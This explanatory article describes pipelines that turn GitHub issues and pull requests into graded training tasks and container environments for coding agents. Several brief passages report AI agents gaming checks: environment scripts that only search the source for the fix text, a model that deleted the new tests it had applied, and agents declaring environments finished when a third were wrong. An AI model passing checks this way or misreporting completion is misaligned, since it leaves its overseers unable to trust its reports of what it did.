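# Turning GitHub issues and pull requests into executable training tasks for coding agents

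## What a mined training task contains

A coding agent is a language model that can use a terminal and a file editor to read a software project, run commands, and change the code. Training one requires exercises that a program can grade. Public code repositories are a large source of such exercises because many projects keep an open record of the problems users reported, the code changes that fixed them, and the tests developers wrote alongside the fixes. Since late 2024, several research groups have built pipelines that turn this record into training tasks, called task instances. Each task instance contains a problem statement, a snapshot of the project, a container in which the project runs, and tests that grade the result.

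Most of the vocabulary comes from everyday software development. A repository contains a project's files and the history of every change to them. Each saved step in that history is a commit, and the version-control program Git can restore the files to their state at any commit. An issue is a numbered entry on the project's page (usually on the hosting site GitHub) in which someone reports a bug or asks for a feature. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that the project's maintainers can discuss and merge into the main version. Its description often names the issue it resolves. A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one part of the program and checks the result against what the developers expect. A container is an isolated software environment with its own system files and installed packages. A tool such as Docker starts it from a stored copy, called an image, so that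 the same code runs the same way on different machines.

### One task, field by field

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev et al., 2025) prints one instance from its collection of 21,336 Python tasks. The instance's fields largely follow the layout that *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) introduced for testing models. The instance comes from the `typedflow` project, and its identifier, `tarohi24__typedflow-68`, joins the owner's name, the repository's name and the number of the pull request, which dates from December 2019.

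The problem statement is the text of the GitHub issue. Its title is "The new syntax doesn't work", and the body says that the syntax does not accept arguments correctly, with the "life" of cache tables as an example. This gives a solver little information. The dataset also stores a language model's rating of the issue text, which is 3. The model was trained on human annotations of SWE-bench tasks, the same annotations used to create SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks with clearer statements and more reliable tests. On the annotators' scale, 0 and 1 mean well specified and 2 and 3 mean underspecified (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-rebench V2*). If the stored score uses the same scale, the showcase example is underspecified.

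The agent starts from the base commit, which is the state of the repository just before the fix. The dataset stores only the commit's 40-character hash (here beginning `2127e74`), which Git can use to recover the files.

The solution patch, also called the gold patch, is the part of the original pull request that changes non-test files. A patch is a text file that lists lines to remove and lines to add. The patch in this task changes one file, `typedflow/nodes/base.py`. The old code stored a whole dictionary of inputs in one assignment, and the new code passes each entry to the `set_upstream_node` method.

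The test patch is the part of the pull request that adds or changes tests. Here it adds one line to a test that already existed:

`assert node_task.cache_table.life == 1`

This check fails on the old code, presumably because the direct assignment skips some bookkeeping that `set_upstream_node` does, and passes after the solution patch is applied. That makes it a fail-to-pass test, and it is the only entry in the instance's `FAIL_TO_PASS` list.

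A second list, `PASS_TO_PASS`, holds tests that pass both before and after the fix and so catch new breakage. The printed example shows this field's name but not its contents. In SWE-rebench the entries come from the tests that the pull request's test patch covers, so for `typedflow` they would be other tests in `test_flow.py`. The 2026 pipeline runs the project's full test suite instead, and the lists in a hosted copy of its dataset, *SWE rebench V2*, range from zero to about 327,000 entries.

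What remains is the environment, a container image that holds the repository and its dependencies so that the tests run. The example contains the install recipe for it, meaning the recorded commands that install the project and run its tests: Python 3.8, the packages in `requirements.txt`, a compiler and other system tools, `pip install -e .` for the project itself, and a `pytest` command for the tests. How a pipeline finds a recipe that works is a large problem of its own. The printed example has no field for the finished image, but a hosted copy of the full table, *mirror SWE rebench*, has two columns for its address, both of which can be empty. A filled-in address from the newer dataset looks like this:

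`docker.io/swerebenchv2/elastic-synthetics:316-f52f0bf`

The last part gives the number of the pull request and the first seven characters of the base commit.

During an attempt, the agent gets the problem statement and the repository at the base commit, but not the solution patch or the test patch. Real projects are large compared with the changes they need. In SWE-bench, the average issue is 195 words long and the average codebase has 438,000 lines, while the average solution patch edits about 33 lines.

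### When a patch counts as correct

The success condition needs only a little notation. Write $C$ for the repository at the base commit, $T$ for the test patch, $\delta$ for the solution patch and $\hat{\delta}$ for the patch that the agent produced. Let $s(t, X)$ be the status, pass or fail, of test $t$ on code $X$. When a pipeline builds the task it runs the tests twice, once on $C+T$ and once on $C+T+\delta$, and compares the results:

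$$F = \{t : s(t, C+T) = \text{fail and } s(t, C+T+\delta) = \text{pass}\}$$

$$P = \{t : s(t, C+T) = \text{pass and } s(t, C+T+\delta) = \text{pass}\}$$

$F$ is the fail-to-pass list and $P$ the pass-to-pass list. The agent's patch counts as correct if and only if

$$s(t, C+T+\hat{\delta}) = \text{pass for every } t \in F \cup P.$$

A usable task needs at least one test in $F$. With an empty $F$, an agent that changed nothing would succeed.

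A grading script (some papers call it a verifier) carries out this check. In the version that Jimenez and colleagues describe, it resets the repository to the base commit, installs the project, applies the test patch, applies the agent's patch, runs the tests and converts the log into a list of tests with their statuses. If the agent's patch does not apply, the script tries to repair the patch's formatting; if that fails too, the score is 0. A required test that does not appear in the log counts as a failure. Tests that failed even with the original fix in place do not affect the score.

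Because the success condition doesn't compare the agent's code with the solution patch, an agent working on the `typedflow` task could correct the cache counter in a very different way and still succeed. This is the main attraction of grading by tests. The weakness of this method is that only the tests count. The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so the evidence that an agent has resolved the issue often comes from a single test.

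The condition is also all or nothing. Jimenez and colleagues sort patches that apply successfully into six outcomes. These include "Breaking Resolved", where every fail-to-pass test passes but some older behaviour breaks, and "Partially Resolved", where older behaviour survives but some fail-to-pass tests still fail. Neither counts toward the resolve rate, which is the percentage of tasks on which an agent's patch passes all required tests. The distinction between partial and full success mattered little for the models of 2023, because most of their unsuccessful patches did not make a single fail-to-pass test pass.

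### From benchmark to training set

Researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released SWE-bench in October 2023 as an evaluation. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and built 2,294 tasks from them. The best model in their main comparison, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

Jimenez and colleagues also released a training split of about 19,000 issues with their pull requests, from 37 other repositories. To get that many, they dropped the requirement that a pull request change any tests. The split came without runnable environments, so a model could learn from it only by imitation. They trained two versions of the open model CodeLlama to write the solution patch, given the issue and the relevant files. The larger one resolved 0.70% of SWE-bench when a simple search method chose the files.

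According to *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the split contained the developers' finished solutions but no record of the steps that led to them, no environment to work in and no signal of success. A trainer could still reward a model for writing something similar to the original patch, and *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) mentions work that did so. But this rule gives a low score to a correct fix that looks different from the original and a high score to a near copy with one fatal error.

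SWE-Gym, released in December 2024, was the first public training set to combine real GitHub issues with environments in which the tests run. It has 2,438 tasks from 11 Python repositories. Pan and colleagues excluded SWE-bench's repositories to avoid contamination, which occurs when a model is trained on benchmark tasks, their solutions or closely related material. The same team extracted 64,689 further instances from 358 repositories and released them without environments, so by 2024 issues paired with fixes were plentiful but runnable environments were scarce.

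### Two ways to train on a task

The simpler use is to collect examples of success. A capable model attempts the tasks, and the trainers save each trajectory, the full record of the agent's actions and the environment's replies. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the trainers use the grading script to find the trajectories whose final patch passed the tests, then fine-tune a second, usually smaller, model on them. Pan and colleagues used 491 successful trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each about 19 turns long. For SWE-smith, Yang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other expert models make 17,906 attempts at 8,686 tasks, and 36% of the attempts succeeded. They kept at most three trajectories per task, because tasks that the expert solved repeatedly made the trained model worse.

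Saved trajectories can also train a verifier, a model that predicts whether an attempt succeeded. Unlike the grading script, the verifier does not run the hidden tests. Pan and colleagues used one to choose among several attempts at the same task.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained makes the attempts. The test result serves as the reward, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the training algorithm makes the actions in rewarded attempts more likely. This requires no demonstrations from a stronger model. Task quality matters more, however, because the model also learns from failed attempts. In the first SWE-rebench paper, Badertdinov and colleagues warn that a vague issue or a flawed test can make a sound attempt look like a failure, and the training then penalises the agent for it. Under rejection sampling, the same flaw mostly wastes a run, since failed attempts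 never reach the training data. A test that accepts a wrong patch harms training under either method.

The five collections in the table all use the format described above, but they differ most in where the problem statement and the tests come from. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) starts from commits, with or without a filed issue, and uses back-translation, in which a language model writes the problem statement from the code change and its failing tests. SWE-smith inserts bugs into working code, so its fail-to-pass tests are existing tests that the bugs break. The second SWE-rebench collection takes its main set from issues and adds more than 120,000 tasks from other pull requests, for which a model wrote the problem statements. That addition, *SWE rebench V2 PRs*, has the same core columns as the `typedflow` example.

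Task counts are a poor measure of variety. SWE-Gym averages over 200 tasks per repository, and nearly a third of its tasks come from the data-analysis library pandas. SWE-smith has close to 400 tasks per repository, while the first version of SWE-rebench has about six.

| Collection | First release | Tasks | Repositories | Languages | Problem statement | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym, by Pan and colleagues | Dec 2024 | 2,438 | 11 | Python | GitHub issue | Pull request |
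| R2E-Gym, by Jain and colleagues | Apr 2025 | 8,135 (4,578 without SWE-bench's repositories) | 10 in the smaller set | Python | Model-written, from commit and failing tests | Commit, or model-written |
| SWE-smith, by Yang and colleagues | Apr 2025 | 50,137 | 128 | Python | Model-written, from inserted bug and a failing test | Project's existing tests |
| SWE-rebench, by Badertdinov and colleagues | May 2025 | 21,336 | 3,468 | Python | GitHub issue | Pull request |
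| SWE-rebench V2 (issue-linked set), by Badertdinov and colleagues | Feb 2026 | 32,079 | 3,617 | 20 languages | GitHub issue | Pull request and full project suite |

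## Selecting pull requests and separating the fix from its tests

The first stage of a pipeline collects records of GitHub activity, pairs issues with the pull requests that resolved them, discards pairs that look unusable, and splits each remaining change into a solution patch and a test patch. This stage doesn't run the projects' code, so it takes much less compute than installing a project and running its tests. Filtering strictly here therefore avoids wasted work later. The filters also determine which kinds of software work an agent can practise on.

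### Collecting and linking the records

GitHub's API lets a script request the details of any public issue or pull request, but it caps the number of requests per hour. The cap severely slows a pipeline that examines hundreds of thousands of pull requests. For the first SWE-rebench, Badertdinov and colleagues avoided it by joining two bulk data sources.

GitHub Archive, a public project that publishes a daily file of GitHub events such as new issues and comments, supplied the issue texts, discussions, labels and dates. It also supplied the merge status and last commit of each pull request. For the code, the team cloned the repositories, copying them to local storage with their full history. Once the pipeline knows which commits belong to a pull request, Git can compute the difference between them from the local copy, without a request to GitHub. The starting pool held about 450,000 pull requests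 with linked issues, from more than 30,000 repositories in which Python makes up over 75% of the code.

The pipeline links pull requests to issues by searching pull request titles and descriptions for statements such as "Fixes #67". When a description contains this statement, GitHub closes issue 67 once a maintainer merges the change into the main branch. False pairs should be rare, because the developer has declared the connection. Missed pairs are probably more common, since a developer may name the issue only in a commit message. A pull request may also fix a bug that nobody reported, in which case there is no issue to link. In the raw data for SWE-rebench V2, only about 9% of the pull requests with tests also had a linked issue. Using the rest requires problem statements from another source.

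*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline from Alibaba's Qwen team that began with about 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025. The team prioritized pull requests with a linked issue because they consider issues the most reliable problem statements. One reason to agree is that people usually write an issue before the fix exists, whereas the author of a pull request already knows the solution and may reveal it in the description.

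### The filters

SWE-rebench keeps a pair only if it meets every condition below. Badertdinov and colleagues give reasons for the conditions on licences and tests. The reasons for the other conditions are inferences from what a gradable task needs.

- The repository has a permissive licence, which lets others reuse and redistribute the code with few conditions. Anyone who publishes a task also publishes part of the project. The accepted licences include MIT, Apache 2.0 and the BSD family, and the team checked custom licences by hand.
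- The issue has the status "resolved". If it stayed open after the merge, the fix may have been incomplete.
- The maintainers merged the pull request into the main branch. At this stage, their approval is the main evidence that the solution patch is any good.
- The pull request does not have several linked issues. If it fixed two problems, its tests would probably cover both, and an agent that had read only one of the issues could fail through no fault of its own.
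- The issue description is longer than 10 characters. This removes empty reports.
- The pull request adds or changes tests and also changes other code. Without tests there is nothing to grade with, and without other code there is nothing for the agent to fix.
- The change affects 1 to 15 files. The upper limit removes bulk edits and sprawling changes that mix several purposes. Chen and colleagues also drop very large changes, to avoid tasks that are too complex or noisy.

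Some of these conditions are very loose. An issue that consists only of "It crashes." passes, because it has 11 characters. The file count is also a rough guide. Badertdinov and colleagues point out that a change to many files may only repeat one simple parameter update, while a change to a single file may come with a vague issue. They set much stricter limits for the 294 tasks in their evaluation benchmark. The issue must be in English and contain 16 to 1,000 words, and the solution patch may change at most three files. The training set keeps the looser limits, which leaves much of the quality control to later stages.

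### Cutting the change in two

Before a pipeline can split a change, it has to compute the right difference between commits. SWE-bench compared the commit where the pull request's branch starts with the commit that merged it. Other developers often merge work in the meantime, so this comparison can pick up unrelated changes, including tests for features not described in the issue. Badertdinov and colleagues give the example of pull request 14821 in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, which this problem kept out of SWE-bench Verified.

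SWE-rebench instead compares the starting commit with the last commit on the pull request's branch. If that commit is no longer available, for instance because someone deleted the branch, the pipeline uses the merge commit. It records which commit it used. The `typedflow` record has the value `head_commit`, so its patches came from the branch. Unrelated changes can presumably still get into the patches when an author updates the pull request by merging the main branch into it.

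The next step is to sort the changed files. For V2, Badertdinov and colleagues recognise test files with a regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns:

`(?i)(test(?:ing|s)?|e2e)`

The first part makes the match case-insensitive. The rest matches any name that contains "test" or "e2e", a common abbreviation for end-to-end tests. Matching files go into the test patch and all others into the solution patch. *SWE-Next* (2026), whose pipeline starts from commits, also divides changes file by file, following SWE-bench's convention.

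A rule this simple can put ordinary code in the test patch. The pattern would classify nearly all of the testing tool pytest as tests if it were applied to full paths, because pytest's source code is in `src/_pytest`. It would miss a support file such as `tests/helpers.py` if it were applied only to file names. The grading script installs any part of the fix that ends up in the test patch. If the whole fix ends up there, the tests pass before the solution patch is applied, the fail-to-pass list is empty, and validation discards the task. A partial mix-up is worse because the task can pass validation even though the grading script overwrites some of the agent's work.

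The opposite error puts test code in the solution patch. Ruby projects that use the RSpec framework give test files names like `user_spec.rb`, which the pattern doesn't match. Some languages also allow tests inside ordinary source files, where Rust unit tests usually go, and a rule that sorts whole files can't separate these tests from the code around them.

If a pull request has only tests of this kind, the filter treats it as having no tests and drops it. If it also has other tests, the result depends on how the pipeline handles a test that is missing from the first run. The inline test is absent from $C+T$ and passes on $C+T+\delta$, so a pipeline that counts absence as failure adds it to the fail-to-pass list $F$. The agent never receives that test, so its patched code $C+T+\hat{\delta}$ normally lacks it too, and the grading script rejects even a correct fix. A pipeline that ignores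 absent tests avoids this problem but loses what may be the best check on the fix.

To handle inline tests, V2 has a language model read the issue and both patches after validation and mark tasks whose solution patch contains tests, so that users can remove those tasks. Inline tests do not seem to make most Rust tasks unusable. When the team ran seven models on 60 tasks from each of five languages, Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 28.9% of the Rust tasks, against 25.2% overall.

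Chen and colleagues use a language model to divide the changes in each pull request into tests and fix, and their pipeline discards pull requests in which the model finds no tests. A model can recognise `user_spec.rb` as a test file and should, in principle, be able to separate an inline test from the code next to it. But its mistakes are harder to predict than those of a fixed pattern, and it has to process every candidate. To reduce the computation, Chen and colleagues use a relatively small model that they trained for the whole pipeline. Their benchmark of 320 pull requests scores the finished environments, so it doesn't separately measure how well the model splits patches.

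Even when the fix and tests are split correctly, the test command can refer to files that no longer exist. SWE-bench builds the command from the file names in the test patch, which can include files that the pull request deleted. SWE-rebench removes these files from the command.

### Choosing repositories

Popularity thresholds save labour because V2 works out the installation steps once per repository and reuses them for all of that repository's tasks. A repository with 4 candidate tasks therefore takes about as much work to set up as one with 70. The thresholds rely heavily on stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like.

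The last row of the table comes from *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a technical report on a language model from the Chinese retailer JD.com. Its thresholds are close to those V2 applies to small languages. Its pipeline also filters candidates by how clearly the pull request is described and how many files it changes.

| Pipeline | Stars | Activity | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | More than 500 | More than 500 pull requests and 100 contributors | Python |
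| SWE-rebench V2, large languages | At least 25 | At least 15 closed issues | Python, Java, Go and others |
| SWE-rebench V2, small languages | At least 10 | At least 1 closed issue | Languages with few repositories |
| JoyAI-LLM Flash | More than 10 | At least 2 merged pull requests | 12 languages |

SWE-Gym's thresholds, which also require at least 300 lines of code and a creation date before July 2022, left 358 repositories. Pan and colleagues had to build the environments partly by hand, so they chose only 11 of these repositories, all with many candidate tasks.

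A project like `typedflow` could not have qualified under these rules. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in a single sequence, so the project had at most 68 pull requests when its developer opened number 68. It could enter SWE-rebench because the first version of that pipeline has no popularity threshold.

For V2, Badertdinov and colleagues report that the stricter thresholds keep about 20% of repositories and about 80% of candidate tasks in the large languages, which cuts the number of projects to set up by a factor of five. In Python, the thresholds keep 2,144 of 10,548 repositories and 152,161 of 184,558 candidates. The kept repositories average about 71 candidates each, compared with about 4 for the dropped ones. In JavaScript, only 12% of repositories and 73% of candidates remain.

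The thresholds make more sense for getting the most tasks from a given budget than for getting variety. In the six languages for which the team gives figures, they remove about 113,000 candidates from more than 30,000 repositories, each of which could have shown an agent an unfamiliar codebase. These candidates were counted before any tests were run, so we don't know how many would have worked. For languages with few candidates, the team relaxed the thresholds to preserve diversity, since the strict version would have discarded most of them.

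### Work that the filters leave out

The filters favour projects whose developers discuss problems in public, write tests with their fixes, and name the issue in the pull request. A lone programmer who commits straight to the main branch leaves no pull request to collect. Linux kernel developers send patches by email, so their work is excluded too. The licence filter removes Ansible, a large automation tool written in Python, because its licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to release it on the same terms. Companies' internal code is also missing, although many agents will presumably work on it.

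The filters also restrict the type of change. V2 includes tasks that its labelling model classed as documentation, user interface or deployment work, but only where the pull request also changed tests. Pull requests that correct an installation guide or add a deployment script usually do not. Pure refactoring fails the filters because it reorganises code without altering what it does, so no behavioural test can go from failing to passing. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* lists refactoring among its task categories, but pass-to-pass tests alone would also accept an agent that changed nothing.

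Few tasks in V2 involve large changes. The median task modifies 3 files and 34 lines, and the 90th percentiles are about 9 files and about 181 lines. An agent trained on these tasks gets little practice in moving a whole codebase to a new framework or redesigning its architecture. Badertdinov and colleagues also note that the next stage requires each project to run in a single container, which limits coverage of systems that need several services or an external database.

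It is unclear how much these gaps harm a trained agent. The V2 team did not train agents on differently filtered subsets, which would test this directly. Some skills may carry over, since finding the right function in a large project helps with a redesign as well as a small bug fix.

Training on these tasks seems unlikely to teach an agent when to leave the code alone. Maintainers close many issues without changing anything, because the report is a duplicate, the user misread the documentation, or the program is behaving as intended. These issues have no merged pull request, so they never enter the pool. Every issue that passes the filters led to a code change, so an agent that replies "this is not a bug" always fails.

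## Building a container in which the project's tests run

A candidate that passes the filters consists only of a commit hash, an issue and two patches. To turn it into a task, the pipeline has to install the project as it stood at the base commit and run its tests. Many projects fail at this step. For SWE-rebench V2, Badertdinov and colleagues got a working setup for only about 20% of the repositories they tried.

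### Why old snapshots are hard to install

A pipeline has to set up a project using only its files, which may be years old, without the help a new programmer could get from a colleague.

In Python, unpinned dependencies cause much of the trouble. A project often lists the packages it needs without version numbers, so the installer fetches the newest releases. Badertdinov and colleagues point out in the first SWE-rebench paper that packages become incompatible with each other over time. Tests that passed in 2019 can therefore fail today even if nobody has changed the project.

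The toolchain (the language's interpreter or compiler and its build tools) also has to suit the snapshot. Code from the time of Java 11 may not build under Java 21, so the V2 pipeline keeps separate base images for Java 11, 17 and 21. A base image is a starting image that already contains the language and common tools.

For projects in compiled languages such as C++, the pipeline must also recompile the code after applying a patch. Python tests use a changed file on the next run, but C++ tests run a program that was compiled earlier and doesn't yet include the change. If the pipeline doesn't recompile after applying the solution patch, it tests the old program twice and finds no fail-to-pass test.

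The test command can be hard to find too. Installation guides are mostly for users, who don't need to run the tests, so the right command may appear only in a Makefile (a file of build commands) or in the settings of the service that checks each new change. The command must also print each test's name and status, because the lists $F$ and $P$ consist of individual tests. Many test tools print only a summary by default.

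Mistakes can take a long time to show up. *Speculative Forking* (Shi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to set up `frostdb`, a database project written in Go. The attempt ran for 19.3 minutes before it failed because the container had no Go toolchain. The second round, with Go installed, took another 9.1 minutes.

It makes sense to build the environment before an agent attempts the task, because a failure during setup gives no information about whether the agent could have fixed the bug. *RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites GitTaskBench, a benchmark that gives agents raw repositories without a prepared environment. In 65% of cases, the agents failed to get the environment working, so they never reached the issue.

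### Configuring by hand, one version at a time

SWE-bench and SWE-Gym relied on people to set up the environments. Both first group a project's candidate tasks by version, since tasks from the same version can usually share an environment. Someone then works out which language version and packages that version of the project needs, and writes down the commands that install it and run its tests. Every candidate task from that version uses the same commands.

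The drawback of manual setup is the labour, which grows with the number of projects and versions. It limited SWE-Gym to 11 repositories. Several teams that automated the work have still tested their systems on tasks from manually configured benchmarks, because it is already known which tests should fail and which should pass in those tasks.

### A fixed sequence of model calls

The first SWE-rebench replaced the person with a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which answers a fixed series of questions but cannot run commands itself.

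1. It groups a repository's candidates by version. The command `git tag` lists the version labels, and the pipeline shortens them so that 1.2.3 becomes 1.2. From each group it takes the most recent base commit.
2. The model receives a list of the repository's files and picks at most ten that are likely to explain the installation, such as `README.md` or `setup.py`.
3. The model reads up to 100,000 characters from these files and writes an install recipe like the one for `typedflow`, in JSON, a text format with named fields.
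4. A script creates a fresh Python environment, runs the recipe's commands in a set order and starts the tests.
5. If a step fails, the model receives the recipe and the last relevant lines of the error log. It diagnoses the error in under 100 words and writes a corrected recipe.

The pipeline generates up to three candidate recipes per task. Badertdinov and colleagues show one for a project that supports Python 3.6 to 3.10, where the model chose 3.9 as a safe middle value. The project's documentation says to run the tests through a code coverage tool, but the model used a plain `pytest` command instead. It also added `pytest` to the packages because the project did not list it. These are sensible guesses, but the pipeline can check them only by running the recipe.

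The method produced a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of repositories. Before the full run, the team compared it with an interactive agent on 18 SWE-bench tasks, each from a different repository. One candidate recipe was enough for 6 tasks, three candidates for 8 and ten candidates for 9. The agent configured 8 tasks with one attempt. Some failures were unrelated to installation. For instance, the pipeline's general-purpose log parsers could not always read Django's test results, because Django prints them in its own format.

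The team chose the fixed sequence because the agent used far more computing resources. The comparison only weakly supports that choice, since one or two tasks out of 18 could easily change the ranking.

After a successful installation, the pipeline records the exact version of every Python package with `pip freeze` and `conda env export`, and uses these versions whenever it rebuilds the environment. This keeps a task from breaking when a package later changes. But the recorded versions are those that happened to work on the day of the build, and they may differ from what the developers had installed when they wrote the fix. The two commands also leave out system packages, such as a compiler that a recipe installs with `apt-get`.

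### A setup agent that works in the container

Badertdinov and colleagues changed their approach for V2 and let the model run commands. Their setup agent uses mini-SWE-agent, a small program that passes a model's commands to a terminal and returns the output. The model is Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model from Alibaba. The agent starts in a container with the base image for the project's language and a snapshot of the repository. It then explores the repository, installs dependencies, reads the errors and tries again.

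The agent's instructions address many of the difficulties above. The agent should prefer commands from the project's documentation or automation files to its own guesses. If the repository holds several projects, it should first find the directory with the main build file. The test command must run the whole test suite, show each test by name and ignore results saved from earlier runs. For compiled languages, the agent adds a rebuild step. The agent should stop if the installation needs a private package source or a password.

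At the end, the agent writes a recipe with only the commands that succeeded and were necessary. Some tests may still fail, since a project can have broken tests of its own. The pipeline then repeats the installation from the recipe to check that it works without the other commands the agent ran.

Test output differs so much between projects that the pipeline also needs a log parser, a short program that turns the raw output into a list of tests and their statuses. The same model writes the parser from sample logs, and the pipeline has the model rewrite it up to five times if it fails on other logs. One or two parsers are usually enough for a repository, but C and C++ projects often need more because their test tools print results in very different formats. Where a test tool can write a structured report, the agent uses that instead of the ordinary output. This helps in Scala projects, for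 example, where the order and names of tests in the ordinary output can change from run to run.

The team compared this agent with a fixed sequence on 103 tasks from three existing benchmarks, each task from a different repository. The tasks cover ten languages, and 55 are in Python. Each method made ten independent attempts per task. An attempt succeeded only if its environment produced exactly the same set of fail-to-pass tests as the manual setup. The table gives the percentage of tasks with at least one success in one, three or ten attempts. Context is the amount of text the model can take in at once, measured in tokens (word fragments).

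| Method | Model | Context | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | Qwen3-Coder-480B | not stated | 12.1 | 14.2 | 15.7 |
| Setup agent | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 32,000 | 17.4 | 30.5 | 46.1 |
| Setup agent | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 32,000 | 20.3 | 37.3 | 59.8 |
| Setup agent | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 32,000 | 25.8 | 42.4 | 58.8 |
| Setup agent | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 128,000 | 27.1 | 44.4 | 62.7 |

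The ability to run commands mattered more than the size of the model. An agent with the 30-billion-parameter model did better than the fixed sequence with a model 16 times as large. Longer context made little difference, and the agent did slightly worse at ten attempts with 64,000 tokens than with 32,000.

Nine more attempts also help the best agent far more than the fixed sequence, adding 35.6 percentage points rather than 3.6. This is probably because the fixed sequence reads much the same files every time and repeats its mistakes, while an agent that takes a different first step sees different errors and reaches a different result.

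The figures for ten attempts are probably somewhat better than a pipeline could achieve in practice. In the experiment, the manual setup shows which of the ten environments is right. A new repository has no such reference, so the pipeline could keep an environment in which only part of the project works. In the full run, the team made only one attempt per repository, to process as many repositories as possible with the available computing power. They expect more attempts to raise the share of repositories set up successfully.

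### A model trained to build environments

The V2 agent installs the project, and a later stage of the pipeline checks whether the fix changes any test result. In SWE-Universe (Chen et al.), the agent does this check itself.

The test patch is already in place when the process starts. The agent has to install the project and write a shell script, `evaluation.sh`, that fails on the buggy code and succeeds on the fixed code. Besides a terminal, it has a `switch-to-resolved` tool that applies the solution patch and a `switch-to-bug` tool that removes it, so it can try its script on both versions of the code as it works. If the tests in the pull request are hard to start directly, the agent may write a new test.

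When the agent submits a script, the pipeline runs it on both states. If the script gives the wrong result on either one, the pipeline reports this to the agent, which tries again up to a limit, for example 100 turns. On held-out pull requests, these retries raised the success rate from 82.6% to 94%. The pipeline also rejects scripts that only search the source code for the text of the fix.

Because the script reports a single result for the whole run, the pipeline needs no log parser and can handle any language with a command line. But that result doesn't list individual tests, so it doesn't show which behaviour an agent's patch repaired or broke.

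The agent runs on the model that Chen and colleagues trained for their whole pipeline by fine-tuning a Qwen model on successful building attempts. The model has 80 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion at a time, which makes it fast. On their benchmark of 320 pull requests, it succeeded on 78.44%, against 77.81% for Claude Opus 4.5. This difference of two pull requests exists only because more of Claude's scripts were of the text-searching kind. Still, the result shows that a small specialised model can match a much more expensive general one. In the full production run, the trained model's success rate was 75.9%.

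C and C++ projects were the hardest for seven of the nine models compared, and C# projects were harder for the other two. The trained model, one of the seven, succeeded on 57.5% of C and C++ projects and 85.37% of Python projects. The finished scripts for C and C++ were also longer, averaging 46 lines compared with 19 for Rust, whose standard build tool handles most projects with the same few commands.

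### Systems that came later

RepoLaunch, from Microsoft, divides the work among several agents. The first chooses a base image and collects the relevant files. The second installs the project and can search the web. The third checks that most tests pass, including those for the core functions. Li and colleagues examined 100 environments that the third agent had approved and found that two were incomplete. The last agent reduces the command history to a short list of rebuild and test commands and writes the log parser.

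The team removed one of these components at a time and tested the system on 152 tasks from manually checked benchmarks. The complete system built 78.9% of the projects. The rate fell to 71.7% without web search and to 67.1% without prepared images for each language. Adding a file editor to the complete system raised its rate to 84.9%, but the team leaves the editor out when creating tasks because an agent that can edit the code might fix the bug that the task is about.

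According to Li and colleagues, the developers of the foundation model GLM-5 used RepoLaunch to create software engineering tasks. RepoLaunch also works on Windows, while most other pipelines produce only Linux environments. In a run on real GitHub issues, it built 70.5% of the Windows candidates.

Another specialised model is DockSmith, which Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKSMITH*, trained at the Chinese company StepFun. Its training data are successful attempts from a pipeline in which four agents gather information, write the container's build file, write the test script and analyse failures. If the same agents keep taking turns without progress, a controller forces a change of strategy. The team gave difficult projects extra weight in training, and estimated difficulty from the build file alone:

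$$\text{Score} = 0.5L + 5R + 3P$$

Here $L$ is the number of non-empty lines, $R$ the number of build commands and $P$ the number of system packages (unrelated to the pass-to-pass list). The training data contains easy, medium and hard projects in a 1:2:2 ratio. In a test with a fixed amount of training, this weighting and the removal of long, repetitive attempts together raised the success rate from 32.2% to 34.9%.

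DockSmith succeeded on 39.72% of Multi-Docker-Eval, a benchmark of 334 tasks in nine languages. Its base model succeeded on 19.46%, and the best general model in the comparison, DeepSeek-V3.1, on 37.72%. Success again depended heavily on the language, from 63% in Go to 19% in Java and 16% in C++. One of the clearest improvements was in applying the test patch, where errors fell by 79% after training. The base model often applied the patch and then restored the original files, which silently deleted the new tests.

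DockSmith submitted an environment for 58% of the tasks, and roughly a third of those submissions were wrong. An agent's judgement that it has finished is therefore not reliable evidence that the environment works.

SpecBuild, which Shi and colleagues presented in October 2026, tries several setups in parallel, for example with different base images, and accepts the first one that its agent considers complete. While a slow command runs, it also predicts how the command might fail and prepares a repair in a copy of the container. For `frostdb`, it predicted that Go was missing, and the whole setup took 11.4 minutes instead of 28.5.

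A wrong environment can finish before a right one, but in practice the benefit outweighed this loss. With three models, SpecBuild's success rate on Multi-Docker-Eval tasks was 6.4 to 12.0 percentage points higher than that of the strongest alternative, and it cut average setup time by 22% to 42%.

### Why the success rates cannot be compared

These systems can't be ranked by their success rates, because the rates come from different tasks and each team defines success differently. SWE-Universe's rate is about three times the V2 agent's, but it may not be three times as good.

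| System | Tested on | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench, by Badertdinov and colleagues | Python repositories in the full run | A working recipe for at least one task | 31% |
| SWE-rebench V2, by Badertdinov and colleagues | 103 benchmark tasks | Exactly the reference set of fail-to-pass tests | 27.1% at one attempt |
| SWE-Universe, by Chen and colleagues | 320 pull requests from GitHub | A script that runs the code and tells the two states apart | 78.4% |
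| RepoLaunch, by Li and colleagues | 152 benchmark tasks | The project's tests run | 78.9% |
| DockSmith, by Zhang and colleagues | 334 tasks in Multi-Docker-Eval | Tests fail before the fix and pass after it | 39.7% |

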